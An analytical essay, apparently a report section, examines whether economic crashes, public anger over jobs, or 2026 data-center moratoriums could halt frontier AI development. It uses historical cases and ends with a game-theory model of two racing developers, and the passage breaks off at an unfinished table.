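Independent inventors, who had produced about 70 percent of American patents in the 1920s, did much worse than corporate labs in the Great Depression. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, compared counties in the same state that had more or fewer bank suspensions. Independent inventors' patents fell 13 percent more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted for 70 years.

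Losing funding seems to have mattered more than losing customers. Babina and colleagues found similar effects when they used other measures of lost local finance, but not when they used falling retail sales or unemployment. Banks seldom financed inventors directly, so bank failures probably mark places where the inventors' private backers had also lost their money.

Large firms' patenting rose in the harder-hit areas relative to other places, partly because young inventors who could no longer work alone joined them. Firms' patents fell nationally, but Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* describes that decline as much smaller and shorter than the one among independent inventors. An earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, found fewer patents but no observable change in how often later patents cited them, which suggests that most of the lost inventions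 were minor.

*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) found that companies with their own labs produced fewer and less influential patents if they were in counties with more bank distress, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was limited because many research companies were in places with healthier banks or didn't need much outside money.

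A financial crisis today would probably also concentrate AI research in companies such as Google that can pay for it themselves. Researchers might then try fewer approaches, but the largest projects would be the most likely to survive.

### Russian science after 1991

Russian research was interrupted for much longer after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. *Research and Development in Russia* (Boesman, 1998) reports that inflation-adjusted spending on research and development fell by about 71 percent between 1990 and 1992 and was 76 percent below its 1990 level in 1996. The number of researchers fell from 1,227,400 to 572,600 over the same six years. Some experts doubt the official statistics, particularly those on military research, but they don't doubt that the decline was enormous.

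In the late 1980s, about 97 percent of support for science in Russia came from the state budget, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Orders from industry also fell. Research institutes almost stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying salaries, and many scientists took other work while staying on their institute's staff list. The government worried more about striking miners and discontent in the army than about protesting researchers.

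The economic collapse explains only part of this decline. Research spending fell from 2.03 percent of GDP in 1990 to 0.86 percent in 1996. If it had stayed at its 1990 share of GDP, it would have fallen by about 44 percent, as the economy did, instead of 76 percent. The rest of the decline came from a change in priorities. About three-quarters of Soviet research had served defense, and the new government wanted to demilitarize. Science also lost prestige when the Soviet ideology that had promoted it collapsed.

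Dezhina and Graham saw the first signs of recovery between 1999 and 2001, but Russia never returned to its earlier level of commitment to research. Research spending is now 0.97 percent of GDP, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026).

A small amount of replacement money had a large effect. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union, at a total cost of roughly $13 million. Applicants needed at least three publications in leading journals since 1988, so Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could compare scientists just above and just below that cutoff. The grants more than doubled the output of scientists near the cutoff and persuaded some to stay in research. One former head of a Russian research foundation estimated that by 1995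 foreign money was paying for about half of Russian basic science.

Grants of $500 could not sustain frontier AI research, which needs expensive computers as well as salaries. But the Russian case shows how much a field's survival can depend on whether a second funder appears. It also shows that knowledge can outlast the institutions that produced it, since about 70 percent of the scientists who emigrated in the first years continued their careers abroad. By one estimate, though, for every scientist who emigrated, ten stayed in Russia but left science for other work.

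### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners and American nuclear power were both in trouble before the oil crisis began in October 1973, although they are often remembered as its casualties.

Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, in March 1971. The federal government had been paying most of the development costs, and Boeing had not finished a prototype. The economy was recovering from a mild recession, but opponents mainly objected to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. Without public money, Boeing gave up the project.

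Britain and France kept paying for their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, and it worked, but few airlines wanted it. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land the same year. Higher fuel prices then made Concorde even harder to run at a profit. Only 14 went into regular service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde was never widely adopted because too few passengers would pay what the flights cost.

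The economic shock did more damage to nuclear power. American utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, which would nearly double it in a decade. After 1973, it grew less than half as fast. At 3 percent a year, electricity use rises by only 34 percent in ten years, so a utility needs about a third as much new capacity as it had planned. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for three decades after that.

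Reactors had also become much more expensive, which helps explain why orders stopped for longer than weak demand alone would explain. Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) estimated that the cost of a unit of nuclear capacity rose by 142 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, and builders had to change designs during construction.

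Delays were especially costly because interest rates were rising. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion to build a reactor and spends it, on average, halfway through construction. If construction takes six years and the interest rate is 7 percent, the utility owes about $1.2 billion when the reactor opens. If it takes 12 years at 12 percent, the utility owes almost $2 billion and has waited twice as long to sell the reactor's electricity.

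France faced the same rise in oil prices, but its government decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil. By 1990 they produced about three-quarters of its electricity. The oil shock could therefore speed up nuclear construction where the state guaranteed the money and the demand.

Even in the United States, deployment continued long after orders stopped, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from less than 5 percent in 1973 to almost 20 percent in 1990, so the industry would have seemed to be growing in the 1980s to anyone who looked only at the power supply.

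### The dot-com and telecom crash

The crash of 2000 to 2002 ruined many investors in internet companies, but internet use kept growing. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Over roughly the same period, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to about six in ten, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

The largest real investments of the dot-com boom were in fiber-optic cable, although websites attracted more attention. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* quotes the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who noticed at the time that telecom companies believed internet traffic was growing tenfold each year when it was only doubling. After three years, a company that trusted the forecast would have prepared for 1,000 times the original traffic but received only eight times as much.

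Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90 percent or more of their peak value. New construction fell sharply because the existing cables could carry far more traffic than anyone needed. But traffic that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so much of the spare capacity eventually became useful. Later internet companies benefited from cheap bandwidth and could hire developers for less than during the boom.

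Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ended in a similar way. Odlyzko considers it the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Investors lost heavily, but trains ran on nearly all the lines that companies had built. Ticket sales could cover the running costs, though they could never repay the original investors.

An AI crash might leave less useful infrastructure behind than earlier crashes did. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, told Transformer that data centers for training AI are poorly suited to most other computing and may be useful for only three to five years. Many are also far from the users they would need to serve. The economic historian Carlotta Perez compared them to expensive steel plants, because they produce something to sell, whereas a railway opens up markets for everyone.

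These are good reasons to doubt that AI infrastructure would benefit the wider economy after a crash as the railways and fiber did. They are weaker reasons to expect AI research to stop, since surviving developers could still use the data centers. But the equipment's short life limits how long the industry could wait for investment to recover. Unlike cable ducts, AI chips probably wouldn't still be valuable after sitting unused for ten years. If investment recovered within two or three years, developers could resume nearly where they had stopped. After ten years, they would have to rebuild most of their computing capacity.

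### The AI winters

AI research has twice lost much of its funding, in periods called AI winters. Disappointment with AI started both, and recession was at most a secondary cause.

In a 1972 report for the government body that funded British science, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems failed when the number of possibilities grew. British support for the field then shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, the field's main American backer, cut its support in the mid-1970s after disappointing results in areas such as speech recognition. The case against AI had already been made before the recession that began in late 1973, though the recession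 may have made money tighter.

Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought them, along with computers designed to run them. In 1987 the market for those computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Many expert systems were also expensive to update and failed in situations their rules didn't cover. The American economy kept growing until 1990, so a recession cannot have started this second winter.

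Each winter lasted five to ten years, depending on which funding one counts. Invention slowed but continued. In 1986, a year before the computer market collapsed, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. In 1989, during the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten postal codes. This research needed only a few people and modest computers, so a university could support it when companies and the military had lost interest.

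Today's frontier research would be harder to sustain in that way, because no university can afford the computing power. But an AI winter also requires a reason to doubt the technology. In the 1970s, AI had almost no paying customers who could contradict the sceptics, and in the late 1980s many customers lost confidence in it. A recession would produce a third winter only if it coincided with similar disappointment in the technology.

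### What ordinary recessions do to research

Companies tend to spend less on research in a recession, although they have a good reason to do more. An engineer who spends a month on a new product isn't improving current production, and that matters less when the company can't sell everything it makes. Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, attributes the fall in spending to how quickly rivals copy inventions. A company that expects only a two-year lead doesn't want to spend those years selling to customers who have little money, so it saves its research for better times, even though the economy would gain if it did the work when labor was cheap.

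Research can also fall in downturns because companies have trouble borrowing. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion and colleagues, 2012) studied about 13,000 French companies between 1993 and 2004, identifying those with credit problems partly by their failures to pay suppliers. Among companies that could borrow easily, research took a larger share of investment in bad times. Among those that couldn't, the share dropped sharply in downturns and did not rise by as much when business recovered. Repeated recessions could therefore do lasting harm to research at companies that depend on lenders.

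Companies' average spending on research usually falls modestly in an economic crisis. In the National Science Foundation's surveys, American companies' spending on research and development fell by only about 4 percent between 2008 and 2010, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Companies can cut factories and advertising more readily than research, because a research team is difficult to rebuild once it breaks up.

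### Recessions and automation

Recessions can speed up the use of technologies that replace workers. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu examined American jobs made up of routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and assembly work. About nine-tenths of the decline in these jobs since the 1980s happened during recessions or within a year of them, and the jobs didn't return when the economy recovered.

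This timing fits the idea that employers put off reorganizing while business is good. A company with plenty of orders loses sales if it stops to install new software and retrain staff. During a slump it loses less, and it may be laying people off anyway.

The timing alone can't show that machines took over the work. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct evidence in nearly 100 million online job advertisements. Employers raised their requirements for education, experience and computer skills more in cities that the recession of 2007 to 2009 had hit harder. The higher requirements were still in place at the end of 2015, after unemployment had fallen, so employers probably hadn't become choosier just because so many people needed work. Companies that raised their requirements more also invested more in equipment,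 which suggests that they had changed how the work was done.

The pattern may not hold outside the United States. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 rich countries. They found no sign that jobs outside the United States recovered more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. American employers can lay people off more easily than most, so they may be freer to use a recession to reorganize.

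Based on the American evidence, AI would probably take over more work during a recession than during an equally long period of steady growth, as long as employers could pay to adopt it.

### When a technology stops for decades

Three features distinguish the technologies that stopped for decades: dependence on a single funder, projects too large to do in parts, and too few buyers. It didn't take all three to stop any of them.

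| Case | Who paid | Size of a useful project | Buyers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American research in the 1930s | Many companies and private backers | Mostly small | Fewer, but still many | Corporate research grew; independent inventors declined for decades |
| Russian science after 1991 | Almost only the state | Mostly small | Very few | Research spending never regained its share of GDP |
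| American supersonic airliner | Mainly the government | Very large | Uncertain | Development ended in 1971 |
| American nuclear power | Many utilities | Very large | Far fewer than expected | No new orders for three decades |
| Internet and telecom after 2000 | Many investors | Small for websites, large for cables | Growing | Investors lost heavily; use kept rising |
| AI in the 1970s and late 1980s | A few agencies, later also companies | Small | Few or disappointed | Funding was scarce for 5 to 10 years each time |

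Having many funders protects frontier AI less than it seems to, because they share the same expectations and could lose confidence together, as telecom investors did. But they would not all be equally short of money, and even a few remaining funders could keep the leading research going, whereas Russian science had no domestic equivalent of Google to fund it.

The size of AI projects is a more serious resemblance to nuclear power. A leading developer needs data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars, and few organizations could take over such a project. But a data center can start running with only some of its chips installed, whereas a half-built reactor produces no electricity. A developer that runs short of money during training can also train a smaller model or release an earlier version. AI would be more like nuclear power if further progress required a single project that only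 one or two companies could afford.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were stopped is customer demand. Anthropic's sales are growing very fast, whereas Concorde's builders struggled to find any airline that wanted the plane. AI customers might pay too little to justify what investors have spent, but so did railway passengers in the 1840s. Revenue only has to cover future costs for research to continue, because bankruptcy can write off old debts.

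The record gives little support to the idea that a recession or market crash alone would stop AI development for long, although half a dozen cases can't establish a law, and people remember dramatic failures and successes better than technologies that were delayed by a few years. Nuclear power is the most relevant reason not to dismiss the possibility. American utilities first stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity had weakened, and rising costs and stricter rules then kept them from starting again. An economic crisis could do lasting damage to AI development in the same way if governments used the pause to impose restrictions that stayed in place after investors regained confidence.

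## Could public anger over jobs stop AI development?

Public anger over jobs probably won't stop AI development unless unemployment rises a lot and voters turn against the research itself. In 2026, Americans voted against data centers almost every time the question was on a ballot, but mainly because they feared higher electricity bills. The limits they won may delay data centers planned for 2028 and later, but they don't stop developers from training more capable models in the data centers they already have.

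### When workers broke machines

In 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines that they blamed for low pay and the hiring of untrained workers. The government sent as many as 12,000 soldiers against them. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death in 1812. The authorities in York hanged 17 men the following January, and manufacturers kept buying machines.

The Swing riots of 1830 did more to hold machines back. Farm workers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from straw, because threshing by hand gave them much of their winter work. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes with threshing machines, then compared these with records of the riots. About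 26 percent of parishes with machines had riots, compared with about 14 percent of the others.

Caprettini and Voth used soil differences to test whether the machines caused the riots, because some other factor, such as large farms that paid badly, could have brought both to the same places. Heavy soils suit wheat, which early threshing machines handled best, so farmers on those soils had more reason to buy one regardless of their workers' mood. Riots were also more common there, which suggests that the machines were a cause. The effect was weaker where workers could find other jobs nearby and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used.

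The government hanged 19 of the rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Many farmers were afraid to use them, and some local magistrates had advised giving them up. The home secretary rebuked the magistrates for this advice.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that the outcome of conflicts over new machines depended on whose side rulers took. Before the Industrial Revolution, European rulers often blocked machines because they feared riots. According to tradition, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would make beggars of her subjects. By 1811 manufacturers had more influence, and the British government worried that foreign competitors would overtake the country if it blocked machines.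 Most of the workers who lost out could not vote, and the law barred them from forming unions.

American West Coast dockworkers got a better deal in 1960. Their union agreed to let employers bring in machinery and drop old rules about crew sizes. In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of the machines. Casual workers got no such promise. The union could win these terms because a strike would have closed the ports. Unlike the Luddites, people who fear losing their jobs to AI can vote, but few could halt their employer's business as the dockworkers could.

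### The vote against data centers

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide until Congress enacts safety rules. The bill has not passed, but several states have acted on their own.

Maine's legislature voted for a pause on data center construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended construction of large data centers for one year, the first such statewide order in the country, Semafor reported. In August, Texas stopped approving new grid connections for data centers, although its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had long courted the industry. The governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon all announced pauses or refusals within one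 week in September, according to ITPro's *A handful of bad actors have done real damage here*, and more than half of Maryland's counties now have a moratorium.

In the midterm elections on November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. Ballotpedia, an organization that tracks American elections, published this count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Most of the other 13 results came from voters rejecting proposals that favored developers. The one measure of the 41 where voters did not favor limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

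Some reports give the result as 46 of 47. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives this as Ballotpedia's total for every measure decided in 2026 up to November 4, including earlier votes such as the one in Monterey Park, California, in June. There, 88 percent of voters chose a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

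Opponents of data centers won these votes even though the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

The governor elections will probably matter more than the local votes. The local measures directly affect perhaps 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of planned data centers, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause in nine states, where developers plan to build 158.6 gigawatts of data centers. More than half of that capacity is in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unexpectedly beat Greg Abbott after promising to go further than he had.

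These governors promised temporary pauses. Most want to stop new construction until their state has written rules on matters such as electricity costs, and some will have to agree on those rules with Republican legislators. The pauses could last months or years.

The election has so far changed expectations more than laws, because new governors take office and most legislatures meet only in 2027. The morning after the election, OpenAI's senior leaders discussed whether to lower expectations for the company's 2027 data center capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and Nvidia fell more than 9 percent. Invesco's *What a slower AI buildout may mean for markets* (2026) attributes much of this to investors asking what would happen if construction took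 longer than expected. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide further measures in December, and campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures to ban large data centers in the state constitution.

### How much of the anger is about jobs?

Electricity is the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in the state, which had about half of the 41 measures, said they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut if their electricity bills kept rising. Others objected to noise, pollution, water use and secrecy about projects. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Exame's *Como os data centers podem definir as eleições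 dos EUA* (2026), 77 percent of Americans feared that data centers would raise electricity prices.

Another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in August 2025, found that 71 percent of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while 61 percent were concerned about the electricity it uses. But concern about jobs hasn't produced a comparable set of laws.

One reason may be that people can fight a data center more easily than a layoff. A town council can refuse a data center's permit, but it can't stop an insurer in another state from automating its claims department. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* quotes the journalist Lila Shroff, who said that opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing Claude but can object to construction at a local meeting. In the same article, the activists Astra Taylor and Saul Levin say a fight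 over land use can also be a way to oppose "job-eating algorithms".

Opinion polls give this idea some support. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only 8 percent of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. The rest could fear a future project or higher bills across the state, but many of them probably also dislike AI or the companies behind it. In CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026), Chris Millay, an analyst at the consultancy Greenmantle, said he thought voters who saw a politician support data centers would ask, "how am I going to trust him with my job?"

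Other evidence suggests that jobs played a small part. If fear of losing jobs to AI had decided the votes, opposition should have been strongest where many people do office work that AI could take over. But Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that researchers at Ohio Northern University found little difference in opposition between cities, suburbs and farming areas in Ohio. Many of the measures were in small towns, where a data center would have brought construction work and tax revenue.

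The anger has also grown much faster than any job losses. In a September 2025 Heatmap poll, 44 percent of Americans supported data center construction and 42 percent opposed it. By August 2026, 75 percent opposed it in their own community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exact figures depend on the question, but the change would still be big even if they were off by a lot. Over the same period, unemployment barely moved, but electricity prices and the number of proposed sites rose.

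Developers can settle a dispute about electricity by paying for their own power plants and grid connections and compensating the neighbors, but they have no similarly cheap way to satisfy a voter whose occupation has disappeared. As a rough calculation based on Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026), a gigawatt of planned data centers represents about $30 billion of investment, or $5 billion a year over six years. Running it nonstop takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost about $700 million at $80 each. If the developer paid twice as much for electricity, the total would rise from $5.7 billion to $6.4 billion a year, or by about 12 percent. Most developers would pay that to keep building.

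### The two-point hypothesis

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blamed AI. The essay defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies, not just worry about AI expressed in polls.

The figure comes from election research. A one-point rise in unemployment has tended to reduce the governing party's share of the presidential vote by about one point. Donald Trump would have lost in 2024 with two points less of the vote, so politicians could not ignore a change of that size. The essay describes the threshold as arbitrary and notes that the research covers ordinary recessions, when output falls as unemployment rises. If AI made the country richer while people lost their jobs, voters might be angrier than in a recession because others were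 visibly doing well.

Angry voters could far outnumber the unemployed. Political scientists have found that people judge the economy partly by how others like them are doing. A nurse whose job is safe may still change her vote if her son can't find his first job and two neighbors have been laid off.

Unemployment would have to rise from 4 percent to 6 percent, putting about 3.4 million more people out of work. At the 2026 rate of job cuts that employers attributed to AI, that would take more than 20 years, even if nobody who lost a job found another. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that even with rapid AI progress, unemployment in 2030 would be 6 percent, only just meeting that threshold.

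AI doesn't have to cause the whole rise in unemployment to provoke public anger, because voters respond to what they believe. If an ordinary recession raised unemployment to 6 percent while hundreds of companies said that AI had made their staff unnecessary, many people would blame AI. Executives who try to please investors by attributing layoffs to AI may therefore be creating a political problem for the whole AI industry.

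The events of 2026 both weaken and support the hypothesis. When the essay appeared, AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important. By November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to an NBC exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters also demanded a moratorium, a concrete and fairly punitive policy, even though unemployment had not risen, so a strong backlash can evidently start from something other than lost jobs.

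However, the essay had treated opposition to data centers as mostly a dislike of local development. On that view, the midterms reflected a different movement, and the backlash over jobs is still to come. The hypothesis could be right about jobs even though AI became a national issue sooner than the essay predicted. But it is only a guess about one threshold, and local job losses could set off a strong reaction in a state such as California well before the national rate rose by two points.

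The essay predicts that voters in such a backlash would demand bans on using AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation, much higher taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Bans and refusals would slow the use of AI but not research. High taxes could slow research if they took money developers spend on it, and breaking up the largest companies would disrupt their research for a while.

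Restrictions on AI use could also prevent the job losses that cause the anger. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek described a future in which regulation and public distrust slow the adoption of AI and keep its effects on jobs manageable, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026). In that case, unemployment might never rise by two percentage points, and a movement driven by job losses could fade while developers kept improving their models.

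### Unions on both sides

Workers disagree about AI partly because some of them build its data centers. The largest sites employ thousands of construction workers for years, though far fewer people once they open. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of construction unions, has supported data centers for this reason. Its members have little to gain from a moratorium, but they can benefit from a pause that ends with new conditions. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants the use of union labor at data centers to be one of the terms for lifting her pause.

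Unions whose members fear automation are more critical. Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* describes labor groups joining rural conservatives and environmental campaigners at local planning meetings. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, includes both construction unions and unions whose members fear automation. In 2025 it asked for workers to have more say in how employers use AI, a demand its construction members could accept much more easily than a ban on data centers.

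The limits that unions have won on AI or automation apply to particular workplaces. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023, and their contract bars studios from requiring them to use AI or counting it as an author. Dockworkers on the East Coast struck for three days in October 2024 and won a contract that keeps out fully automated equipment. Both groups could stop work that their employers needed at the time, but neither contract affects how anyone trains an AI model.

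Office workers would find this harder to copy. Fewer than one in ten employees of private American companies belong to a union, and membership is especially rare among programmers and in finance and insurance. A strike is also a weak threat against an employer who already plans to do without the strikers. Geoffrey Miller expects that lawyers, accountants and programmers would organize, which is more plausible at elections than at work. They tend to vote, they know how to campaign, and they could donate before their money ran out.

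The electricians who build data centers have the kind of power the dockworkers had in 1960, because developers can't do without them yet. But the boom has given them plenty of work. They would be more likely to turn against it if construction slowed or robots began to take their own jobs.

### What a moratorium does to frontier research

A moratorium on new construction leaves existing data centers running, and it usually spares those under construction. State law often protects projects that already have approvals, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains. Cleanview counts 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide, compared with 62.7 gigawatts in operation shortly before the election. Finishing those sites alone would raise capacity by 90 percent.

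Earlier restrictions had little effect on total construction. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted more than 400 state and local moratorium actions since January 2026, up from 45 in the previous three years combined, yet capacity under construction grew by nearly 50 percent in the first half of the year. Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management cited these figures in a note after the election and called the opposition "more bark than bite, so far", according to Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia*. She added that many restrictions were temporary and that only one of the 16 state legislatures that considered a moratorium had passed a bill.

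Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That figure probably understates the effect of public opposition, because developers may often give up before a town passes a ban. They canceled a record number of proposed projects in the first quarter of 2026 after local protests.

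Most data centers due in 2027 were already under construction by the election, but nearly two-thirds of the capacity expected in 2028 could face delays, according to Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026). Texas alone accounts for 41 percent of it. Aliaga considered construction from 2028 onward the most exposed, because those projects still need permits, power and finance.

The method used earlier for an investment crash gives an idea of how much research this could delay. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency would both normally triple in 2028, but two-thirds of the year's new compute never arrives. Compute then grows by a factor of 1.67 instead of 3, and effective compute by a factor of 5 instead of 9:

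ln 5 / ln 9 = 0.73 years, or a little under 9 months

Developers would make 9 months of progress in 12, so they would end the year about three months behind. If two-thirds of the new compute planned for 2029 also failed to arrive, they would be about five months behind. These estimates of the effect on compute are high because they assume that every threatened project stops and nobody builds a replacement.

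Companies would build some of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Candidates who wanted a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and states such as Utah had no election for governor. Aliaga expected some investment to move to friendlier states and countries. Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia that same week, although Cleanview considered the timing a coincidence. Moving takes time, because a company that has spent two years arranging land and power in Georgia would have to arrange them again in Oklahoma. It may also have to wait for a grid connection behind other companies making the same move.

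Many of the new local rules limit the size of data centers instead of banning them. Voters in several Ohio towns chose a cap of 25 megawatts. A developer would need 40 sites of that size to replace one gigawatt campus, which would be awkward for training one large model but less of a problem for serving customers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays.

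The pauses would affect some developers more than others. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states whose new governor supported a pause during the campaign. Anthropic warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or prevent facilities it needs. Aliaga thought tougher conditions might benefit rich companies by driving out speculative projects. A company that already has approved sites and power would also gain while its rivals waited for theirs. A moratorium could therefore concentrate frontier research in fewer companies even while slowing it overall.

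If compute became scarce, developers could raise prices, reducing customer demand and freeing capacity for their researchers, so the public might feel the shortage first. The worst case for developers is a long pause in data center construction that also frightens lenders, because companies that borrowed to build the sites need them to open on time. The November fall in share prices shows that an election can worry investors, though most analysts still expected construction to become slower and more expensive, not to stop.

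### Laws that would bind research directly

At least two bills in Congress come much closer to stopping runaway AI development. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act and a bill on superintelligence from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would both prohibit recursive self-improvement, as Minevich explains in *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (2026). A developer with plenty of chips would still have to keep people in charge of the research. If the government could enforce it, such a law could slow the dangerous part of AI development without closing any data centers.

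The public seems open to stopping AI development. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. But an advocacy group chose the questions, and most respondents had probably not thought much about the subject. Votes against data centers are better evidence of how much people care, because those voters give up tax revenue and jobs for their town, while poll respondents give up nothing.

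Politicians have followed the stronger public feeling, which is opposition to data centers. Candidates from both parties promised to restrain them, and in Ohio both candidates for governor wanted a pause. The bills against AI self-improvement come from a few progressive Democrats. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found that even state bills about AI and work were modest, mostly limiting how employers use AI to monitor workers or decide whom to hire and fire.

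After the midterms, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, wrote that the results might change policy on "the broader tech sector itself" as well as on data centers, Cameron reports. Democrats will control both houses of Congress in 2027. Before the election, the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber said that losing the Senate could push Republicans toward tougher AI bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). His examples included a bill to make AI companies liable for harm, which might make developers more careful but would not forbid any research.

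Trump supports the industry and can veto any bill Congress passes until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The investment bank Morgan Stanley's main forecast was that the federal government would not impose a national moratorium, according to Fortune (2026), and a ban on self-improvement has fewer open supporters and less public anger behind it.

States could act sooner, but they can regulate data centers more easily than research. Texas can refuse to connect a data center to its grid. If California banned self-improving AI, a developer could move the work to another state, and its researchers might be able to keep using the same computers, since many are already outside California. California's voters also seem less hostile to the industry's owners than the data center votes suggest. On the day one California community voted to ban data centers,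 a statewide tax on billionaires appeared to be heading for defeat.

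## Why would developers and governments continue through a crisis?

Developers would probably continue through a crisis because each would expect to lose more by stopping alone than by carrying on. The US government would probably help them, because its leaders want to stay ahead of China and fear a collapse in AI shares. Rising costs would push out weaker developers long before stopping the strongest one.

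### A race between two developers

Imagine two equally capable developers racing to build the first AI that can do nearly all AI research. The winner gains 100. The loser loses 20, because its customers and staff leave for the winner. Continuing costs each developer c, whoever wins. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning and can expect:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 − c = 40 − c

If only one continues, it wins for certain and gets 100 − c, while the one that stopped still loses 20. If both stop, each gets 0.

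Suppose two developers are racing and continuing costs each of them 50. If both continue, each can expect a net loss of 10, so both would be better off if they stopped together. But a developer that stops while its rival continues loses 20, and if its rival stops, it can continue and make a net gain of 50. Each therefore continues, whatever it expects the other to do. The same kind of trap leads firms to automate more than is good for them as a group.

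| Cost of continuing | What the developers do | What they can expect |
|---|---|---|
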